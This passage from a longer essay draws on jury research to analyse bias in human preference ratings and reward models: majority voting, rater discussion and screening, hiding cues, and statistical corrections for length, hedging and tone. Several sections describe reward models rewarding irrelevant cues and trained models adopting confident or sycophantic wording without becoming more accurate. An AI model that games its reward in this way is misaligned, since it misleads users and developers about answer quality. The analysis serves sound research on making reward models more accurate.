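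### Jurors alone and in groups

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) asked in *Bias in Judgment* whether groups are more biased than individuals. A researcher can test this by running a mock trial with and without something jurors should ignore, such as newspaper stories about the defendant, and measuring how much the conviction rate changes. If it changes more for juries than for jurors deciding alone, discussion has increased the bias.

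A review comparing bias in groups and individuals found fewer than 30 studies. They covered 15 biases, and seven of them had only one study each. Groups amplified a bias more often than they reduced it, but there were many exceptions. In the one study of spurious arguments by lawyers, the arguments swayed groups more than individuals. That study is the closest to the problem of persuasive AI answers.

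Kerr and colleagues explain the exceptions with a simple model. Most juries reach the verdict that the majority favoured at the start. Suppose juries of eleven always do, and a newspaper story makes each juror 10 percentage points more likely to convict.

| Case | Jurors who convict, without → with the story | Juries that convict, without → with the story | Effect on juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 45% → 55% | 36.7% → 63.3% | 26.6 points |
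| Lopsided | 5% → 15% | 0.0% → 0.3% | 0.3 points |

A majority vote more than doubles the effect of the same bias in a close case and almost eliminates it in a lopsided one. It would also amplify the effect of good evidence that moved jurors from 45% to 55%, so in close cases it makes groups more responsive to whatever moves their members, whether that is evidence or bias.

In an experiment by Kaplan and Miller, jurors deciding alone thought a defendant guiltier when his own lawyer behaved obnoxiously than when the prosecutor did. The difference disappeared after ten minutes of discussion in groups of twelve. Kaplan concluded that juries talk mainly about the evidence, which outweighs private bias. But the evidence in the experiment was either strong or weak, so every group started near one end of the scale, where the majority model predicts the same result even if discussion doesn't make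 anyone think more clearly.

*Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan, 1999) tested this with damaging pretrial publicity. Juries were more biased than individual jurors in a moderate case and less biased in an extreme one, as the model predicted. This is a problem for rating, because cues matter most when two answers are close.

### Awards that rise with discussion

Discussion can also move a group away from where its members started. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 3,000 people in over 500 mock juries. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of the awards their members had favoured beforehand.

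Majority influence can't explain why deliberation pushes awards above the median juror's figure. If jurors simply voted on amounts, the median would win, because no majority would want to go higher or lower. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that arguments for a larger award are more persuasive than arguments for a smaller one. When juries rated how severe the punishment should be, without naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. It also made dollar awards even more erratic.

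Raters who discuss scores might drift in a similar way. A developer can check for this by collecting private scores before the discussion and comparing their median with the group's score.

### Mistakes that discussion corrects

The best evidence for deliberation comes from *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989), which examined what juries say as well as what they decide. Ellsworth showed 216 adults a two-and-a-half-hour video of a murder trial and recorded 18 juries deliberating for an hour each. The dead man's razor had been found folded in his back pocket, which made it hard to believe that he had attacked the defendant with it. Juries raised this point, dropped it and came back to it. Some jurors suggested that he had put the razor away after being stabbed, or that a passer-by had done it for him, and the others eventually talked them out of these explanations.

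After the hour of deliberation, no jury still had an important fact wrong. Jurors answered an average of 8.8 of 14 factual questions correctly, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. They also did better than people who had watched the trial but not discussed it.

Discussion did not improve the jurors' understanding of the law. They answered an average of 11.7 of 18 true-or-false questions correctly, no better than people who hadn't deliberated. When a jury changed its mind about a legal point, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one 48% of the time. Ellsworth concludes that juries don't recognise the right legal answer when they hear it. The case was simple and none of the juries reached a verdict in the time allowed, so the study gives little indication of how well they would have handled technical evidence.

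Kerr and colleagues describe work by Patrick Laughlin that explains the difference. When a correct answer can be demonstrated, one person who knows it can persuade the whole group, a pattern called "truth wins". The group must have enough information, agree on what counts as a good argument, and be able to recognise the solution when they hear it, and whoever has the solution must be able and willing to explain it. An argument about the razor meets these conditions, but one about the legal meaning of premeditation doesn't if nobody in the room can say who is right.

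Groups can also adopt an error because it is easy to argue for. People commit the conjunction error when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In an experiment by Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins, people answered such questions alone and then in groups of four. When one member had avoided the error, the group avoided it only 27% of the time. Even when all four had avoided it, the group did so only 63% of the time, though there were just 16 such cases. Across all 567 cases, individuals were right 34% of the time and groups 27%. Added detail makes a story less probable but often more coherent, so a fluent AI answer could easily encourage this error.

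The results for scientific evidence are mixed. In the experiment by Salerno and colleagues with two opposing experts, discussion moved the average verdict about 1.2 points towards the better expert on the 22-point scale, whether or not the lawyers had exposed the flaws in the other expert's research. A more detailed analysis suggested that when the lawyers hadn't exposed the flaws, jurors who don't much enjoy hard thinking became less accurate, but this could be chance. Jurors who favoured the better expert were also more persuasive when they mentioned things like credentials and fees, which had no bearing on whose research was better, and mistaken jurors could presumably persuade others the same way.

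A single forceful member can distort a jury's discussion. Ellsworth had to discard one jury because a member who had recently starred in *12 Angry Men*, a play about a juror who wins over the other eleven, dominated the deliberation with arguments from the script.

### Pooled votes

Rating projects usually avoid such influence by having each rater work alone. The developer then combines the votes, most simply by taking the majority's choice as the label. If each of five raters is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

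10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms cover the cases where three, four or five raters are right. Suppose raters are normally right 60% of the time, and a persuasive cue in the wrong answer lowers this to 45%.

| Number of raters | Majority right, no cue | Majority right, cue in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% |

Pooling votes averages out independent errors, but it strengthens a bias the raters share. If the cue has pushed p, the probability that a single rater is correct, below one half, adding more votes makes the pooled label more likely to be wrong.

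A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater even when raters are right more than half the time on average. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the comparisons and 30% of the time on the other half, where the wrong answer is persuasive. Their average accuracy is 60%. The majority of five independent raters is right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or 58% overall.

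Majority labels also exaggerate how strongly raters prefer an answer. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a vote of 55 to 45 for the wrong answer corresponds to a lead of 0.20. If the reward model is trained only on the majority's choice, the wrong answer wins 59% of the time and its apparent lead grows to 0.38. The lead of a right answer that 60% of raters prefer grows by about the same factor, from 0.41 to 0.77. The effect on the trained model is like nearly halving β, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training on every vote separately avoids the exaggeration without extra labelling, but it doesn't remove the bias.

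### Discussion among annotators

Researchers who study juries also use annotators to label what jurors say, and these annotators discuss their disagreements. Ellsworth's coders sorted each remark by topic and judged whether it was correct. When two coders labeled the same jury, they agreed on 72–80% of the labels for facts and 73–87% of those for points of law. They settled every difference by discussion and met weekly with Ellsworth. Salerno and colleagues had two coders independently label a fifth of their transcripts. The coders agreed on more than 86% of the labels for the kind of argument a juror had used, and they discussed the labels they disagreed on before dividing up the remaining transcripts.

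In both projects, discussion produced a single set of labels and probably a shared understanding of the categories. Neither team tested whether the agreed labels were more accurate than those from a majority vote. Coders who meet with the professor in charge may also agree because they defer to her.

The costs are easier to estimate. At $18 an hour, the rate that Liu and colleagues paid their debate judges, five separate three-minute votes cost $4.50. A ten-minute discussion among the same five people adds $15. If they discussed only the comparisons they disagreed on, they would discuss 62% of all comparisons in the example with two halves, and the average cost per comparison would be about $13.80.

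The return on this money depends on whether raters can demonstrate the right answer. On the misleading half of the comparisons, at least one of the five raters is right 83% of the time. If that rater can always convince the others, accuracy on this half rises from 16% to 83%. If the group follows its majority, accuracy stays at 16% and the developer has wasted the money. On the remaining 17% of these comparisons, all five raters agree on the wrong answer, so nothing prompts a discussion.

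Discussion among raters is worth paying for when they can point to a line in a document, run a program or check a sum. For advice and style, the result would mostly reflect which rater argues best.

Ellsworth's juries also suggest how to run the discussion. Half of them began with a vote. The other half talked more, raised more facts and spent more time on the important issues, perhaps because people defend a position once they have announced it. Raters could vote privately and then discuss the evidence before anyone reveals a choice. The developer would keep five independent votes and could check whether the discussion improved on them.

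### Choosing raters who are harder to sway

A developer might instead look for raters who are less easily persuaded. American courts let lawyers question potential jurors and reject some of them, but lawyers do this to win the case rather than to find people who judge well. Ellsworth says that lawyers "select jurors for incompetence". They may challenge people who know something about the subject of the case, and many better-educated people are excused anyway.

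Jurors don't choose their own leaders any more carefully. In ten of her 18 juries, the members picked a man who said he had experience. Of all the foremen, 39% had actually served on a jury before, compared with 36% of the other members.

Developers want accurate raters and can test for accuracy, but a badly designed test can favor less accurate ones. Suppose most raters choose the more confident answer 80% of the time, while a careful minority choose the right answer 80% of the time. When the more confident answer in a pair is wrong, the majority's label will usually be wrong too. On those pairs, a typical rater agrees with the majority's label 80% of the time and a careful rater only 20%. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing with the majority would therefore lose the careful ones first. Scoring raters on questions with known answers avoids this problem.

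Testing directly for resistance to persuasion is harder. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates that people had made after seeing an anchor. Most tests of how easily a person is anchored had very low reliability, so someone who seemed resistant on some questions could easily seem susceptible on others. In the few cases where reliability was acceptable, the researchers doubted that the scores measured susceptibility to anchoring at all. Anchoring clearly affects people on average, but these tests can't identify the individuals it affects least.

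A test of susceptibility to confident wording could fail for the same reason. Suppose a rater judges 50 pairs in which the wrong answer sounds confident and 50 in which it doesn't. The test measures her susceptibility as the difference between her two scores, which has a margin of error of about 20 points from chance alone. If confident wording lowers the average rater's accuracy by 15 points, and raters' true susceptibility has a standard deviation of 5 points, about four-fifths of the variation in test results is noise. A developer who kept the better half of the raters would lower their average susceptibility from 15 points to about 13. With 16 times as many test questions, the same selection would lower it to about 11.

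Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that screening raters may achieve little. They had excluded from their reading task anyone who simply agreed with the model, yet the remaining raters still accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained.

### Consistency as a filter

Another way to screen raters is to check whether they agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues did this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), using two datasets with scales of about 100 points. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were. The team used software to find similar prompts rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

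By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

The figure for PluriHarms is hard to interpret because it rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

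Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such scores don't reflect a preference. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or construct an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind. Someone who forms a view this way should be easy to sway with a cue, so there is good reason to suspect that inconsistent raters are also more persuadable, though Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this.

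A rater's consistency doesn't prove resistance to persuasion. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass any test that repeats the same pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues make a related point about raters who always take "helpful" to mean "informative". These raters look reliable but may not be judging what the developer had in mind.

Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms also reversed the majority's view on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent half of the raters had scored prompts 13.19 points higher for harm than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents that gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

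Part of that gap may come from the scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has no room to be inconsistent by 15 points, unlike someone who uses the middle of the scale. Some people who pass the filter may therefore be strict rather than careful.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency, though small effects are possible. But the raters removed for inconsistency tend to see less harm in the prompts, so a model trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests. Whether this would be an improvement depends on whether the lenient scores were mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

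Courts have faced the same problem when they exclude people from juries. In a 1972 case that Ellsworth quotes, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that excluding a group "deprives the jury of a perspective on human events" that may be important without anyone suspecting it. This objection is stronger for ratings of preference than for ratings of fact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, and that neither is wrong. Filtering out one of them makes the data more consistent but removes a legitimate preference. On a question of fact, a developer can use known answers to find out who is mistaken.

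Repeated items are more useful for measuring a whole pool of raters than for deciding which raters to dismiss. A developer can repeat some pairs with only the tone changed to test how susceptible raters are to tone. If the test measures one rater's susceptibility to within 20 points, it measures the average of 100 raters to within about two.

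## Hiding irrelevant cues or correcting for them statistically

If most raters are biased towards long or confident answers, collecting more votes or hiring more selectively won't remove the bias. A developer can instead hide these cues from raters, or estimate their effect on raters' choices and subtract it afterwards. Courts have long hidden irrelevant cues from juries, but they can't subtract a cue's effect, because each jury decides a single case and nobody can estimate from one verdict how much the cue contributed.

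### Evidence that jurors never hear

Judges apply the rules of evidence mostly by keeping material from the jury. Before a trial, each side discloses its evidence and can ask the judge to exclude some of what the other side plans to present. The judge weighs how much an item would prove against how much it might prejudice the jurors. For example, a defendant's old conviction may be weak evidence that he committed this crime but still make jurors more willing to convict him.

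Sometimes jurors hear inadmissible evidence anyway, because a witness mentions it by accident. The judge then usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) pooled 175 tests of such instructions from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect.

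The effect that remained was small but consistent, according to the passage that Sklansky (2013) quotes in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, jurors ignored it more successfully if the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than if the judge gave no reason or said it was obtained illegally. People probably find it easier to ignore evidence when they agree that it proves little, whereas an illegally recorded confession can still be strong evidence of guilt.

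Sklansky thinks that lawyers and psychologists have been too pessimistic about these instructions. In the 33 published experiments he lists, some instructions worked, some failed and a few backfired. Several experiments compared instructed jurors only with jurors who had never heard the evidence, so they could show whether an instruction worked perfectly but not whether it helped at all. This objection is fair for courts, which can't undo what a jury has heard. But a developer can hide a cue instead of telling raters to ignore it, so the right comparison for a developer is with people who never saw the cue.

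Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, made this comparison with 624 online mock jurors. One group never learned of the defendant's old conviction, a second heard about it without any objection, and a third heard about it and was told to disregard it. A fourth group received the same instruction, but also promised to comply, gave advice to future jurors, heard why the conviction was irrelevant, and read a defence lawyer's suggestion that the prosecution had raised it because its case was weak.

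The conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so the remedies had little to remove. The fourth group convicted less often than the third, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). The fourth group also convicted less often than the group that never heard of the conviction. That difference could be chance, but the additions may simply have helped the defence. The case for withholding cues therefore rests mainly on the meta-analysis and on the fact that a cue can't sway people who never encounter it.

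### What raters don't need to see

A developer can hide most of the cues discussed so far, at some cost in information.

| Cue | How to hide it | What raters lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | Leave it off the screen | A clue to reliability |
| Formatting | Show both answers as plain text | Lists and headings that make an answer easier to use |
| Length | Pair answers of similar length | Comparisons between brief and full answers |
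| Stated confidence | Delete hedges and assurances | A warning that the answer may be wrong |
| Wording | Have a model rewrite both answers in one style | Clarity, tone and signs of confusion |

Names are the easiest cue to hide, and raters normally judge anonymous answers already. But the writing style can reveal which model wrote an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models score answers higher or lower depending on how closely they resemble the style of particular language models. Raters who use several chatbots every day may recognise these styles too.

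Rewriting both answers hides several cues at once, but it is the riskiest method. The rewriting model has to keep every claim, including the false ones, and change only how they are presented. It might instead correct an error or smooth over a contradiction, the flaw that most often exposed wrong explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment. It might also drop a qualification that made a claim true, or delete "I'm not sure" and so present a guess as fact.

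The closest tests of rewriting used reward models instead of raters. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to change the tone of the answers in a random 1% of a popular set of 160,800 human comparisons, while keeping their meaning. A reward model trained on the set agreed with people's choices on 74% of the original pairs and 71% of the rewritten ones. The odds of a new disagreement were 13% higher when the rewrite made the preferred answer less positive.

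This drop may have occurred because the rewriting destroyed something that people had rightly valued, or because it removed a cue on which the reward model had wrongly relied. No rater saw the rewritten answers. To find out which explanation is right, a developer could take questions with known answers, have one group of raters judge the original pairs and another the rewritten ones, and compare their accuracy.

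A reward model can learn to reward a cue even if the cue is perfectly hidden from raters. Suppose raters judge answers rewritten to hide their tone and always pick the correct one, and the developer then trains the reward model on the original texts, labelled with the raters' choices. If the confident answer is correct in 60% of pairs, it wins 60% of the time. A reward model that can't check correctness will then give a confident tone a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, because tone is the best predictor available. The language model can later adopt the tone without becoming more accurate.

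### Subtracting a cue's effect

With thousands of votes, a developer can estimate how much a cue influenced them. The method adds a term for each cue to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁(length_A − length_B) + γ₂(lists_A − lists_B) + …)

Each γ is the weight of one cue when the other cues are equal. The developer estimates the scores and the weights together, then sets every γ to zero. The formula then predicts how people would choose between answers with the same length and number of lists.

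Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, meet in 500 comparisons. X gives the longer answer in 400 of them and wins 240 of those (60%). It gives the shorter answer in the other 100 and wins 35. Overall, X wins 55% of the time and seems to be better. Let the length term be +1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. X's lead, d, and the weight of length, γ, then satisfy

d + γ = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41
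d − γ = ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62,

which gives d = −0.11 and γ = 0.51. With γ set to zero, X wins only 47% of the time.

The corrected figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with 4 for the original 55%, because X gave the shorter answer in only 100 comparisons. After this correction, the votes don't show whether X or Y is better.

The correction also assumes that length is worth nothing in itself, but X's longer answers may contain something useful. If 0.2 of the 0.51 reflects useful content, X should get back 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because its length term averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. That makes the two chatbots almost exactly equal. The developer can't tell from the votes how to divide the 0.51. That requires judging whether the extra text helps, which is the kind of judgement that length had distorted.

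Reward models are harder to correct than chatbot rankings. A ranking gives each chatbot one score, but a reward model computes a new score from every text and can work out the length for itself. Adding a length term during training doesn't stop the rest of the model from rewarding length as well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a correction that developers can apply to the finished scores:

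corrected score = r − g × length,

where g is the weight of length in a regression of the scores on all the listed cues.

### Length and style from 2024 to 2026

Length was the first cue to receive much attention. By 2024 several teams had reported that reward models gave long answers higher scores and that models trained on human preferences became wordier. *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the operator of Chatbot Arena, opened with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on the site and Claude so low. It adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, which changed the order of the models.

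LMArena's extension, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), added the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Chen and colleagues warn that the analysis is observational. Cheerful answers may also be better, in which case the correction would remove some of the effect of quality along with that of cheerfulness.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the cue deliberately. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o exaggerate one cue in an answer, then rewrite the result to remove it again. Both versions had passed through GPT-4o, so both contained any traces it left. A developer who rewrites answers for raters should likewise rewrite both answers in a pair.

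For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four reward models scored the same pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. Their training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it, and the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when only one used them. The reward models seem to have amplified some mild preferences in the data.

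To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer showed a cue, added the cue to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. The models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, falling by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection.

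For sycophancy, the reward models had already chosen the flattering version less often than people did, and the training made them choose it even less often. That is an error if the aim is to match human taste, but it may be an improvement if the aim is to resist flattery. A reward model that matched swayed raters perfectly would get a perfect score for matching human taste, but it would still reward whatever had swayed them.

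Revel and colleagues measured how much a reward model's scores depend on 19 features of an answer, as labelled by another language model. The developers wanted to reward only two of these features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on human comparisons raised the weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Such training can therefore reduce the weight of an irrelevant cue, though here it didn't eliminate it. Some of the labels changed when a different language model assigned them, so the exact weights are uncertain.

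Newer reward models can have the opposite fault, a bias against longer answers. Fein and colleagues gave five of them mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer in two versions, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. An older reward model picked the right answer much more often when it was padded. Several recent ones picked it less often. Fein and colleagues link this to training data curated to counter a preference for length.

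Hedging caused a larger problem. When the right answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

Fein and colleagues corrected these biases inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The team averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

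h_new = h − (p · h)p.

The correction reduced the biases for length and hedging without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. The corrected models tended to prefer direct answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong. The method did not work well for sycophancy or for the styles of particular models, which evidently don't correspond to a single direction.

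*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model to separate features that should determine the score from those that shouldn't. The model's average scores for mathematics answers barely changed as the answers grew longer. That is reassuring if length made no difference to the quality of those answers, but a fault if the longer ones were better.

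### When training moves to another cue

A correction can do well on the test designed to evaluate it and still make the trained model worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward model and a length penalty, repeating each setting four times.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
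| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. Without it, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Hedges add words, so a length penalty favours dropping them, and the reward model may well score the blunter answers higher. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success.

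The experiment doesn't fully explain why accuracy on open questions fell. Shorter answers may have given the model less room to reason. The experiment also used one small model and one reward model, so the drop may be larger or smaller in other systems.

Correcting for one cue can lead training to favour another, because cues tend to occur together. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore also encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

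Tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out, because the language model in training will write new answers, and the corrected reward model may push it towards a kind that the test set barely contains. Lamparth and colleagues proved that one correction can have four different outcomes, depending on the model that developers start from. It may improve the answers, improve them while adding a new bias, add a bias without improving them, or make them worse by removing too much. All four can produce identical results on the fixed test, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

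They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also hide a failure. The team re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. The same-prompt result matters more because training depends on comparisons between answers to one prompt.

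Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by briefly training a model with the corrected scores, or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scored, using at least two starting models from different families. The developer then checks correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, though even this test covers only the cues on the list.

### Measuring what remains

To find out how much influence a cue still has after a correction, a developer can borrow the design of a mock trial. For each of a set of questions with known answers, the developer writes a right and a wrong answer, each in a confident and a hedged version. Because the developer planted the errors, there is no dispute about which answer should win. Wu and Aji used a related method in *Style Over Substance*, giving crowdworkers, experts and language models machine-written answers with deliberate flaws to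 judge.

Two of the possible pairings are enough to separate the weight of tone, t, from that of correctness, c. In one, the right answer is confident and the wrong one hedged, so the right answer leads by c + t. In the other, the wrong answer is confident and leads by t − c. If the confident answer wins a share P₁ of the first kind of pair and P₂ of the second, then

t = ½[ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) + ln(P₂/(1 − P₂))]
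c = ½[ln(P₁/(1 − P₁)) − ln(P₂/(1 − P₂))].

The raters in the opening example who could barely check answers would produce shares of 67% and 57%, which give t = 0.5 and c = 0.2. Suppose a correction changes the shares to 60% and 50%. Then t falls to 0.2 and c stays at 0.2, so the correction has removed more than half the influence of tone and none of the influence of correctness. If it had instead made choices more random, both weights would have shrunk. With 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the margin of error on either weight is about 0.09.

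The same test works for raters, reward models and AI judges, so a developer can see where a bias enters. If raters show t = 0.1 and the reward model trained on their choices shows 0.5, better instructions for raters won't solve the problem. But the planted errors have to resemble the ones that models really make, because a reward model may catch a wrong sum and miss an invented source.

Such tests can't find a cue that nobody thought to vary. To find one, a developer needs fresh answers from the model in training, including answers to questions with known solutions. If approval rises from one round to the next but accuracy on those questions doesn't, something other than correctness is raising the raters' judgements or the reward model's scores. The developer can then compare the wrong answers that were preferred with the right ones that were rejected, look for what the preferred answers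 have in common, and vary that in the next test.
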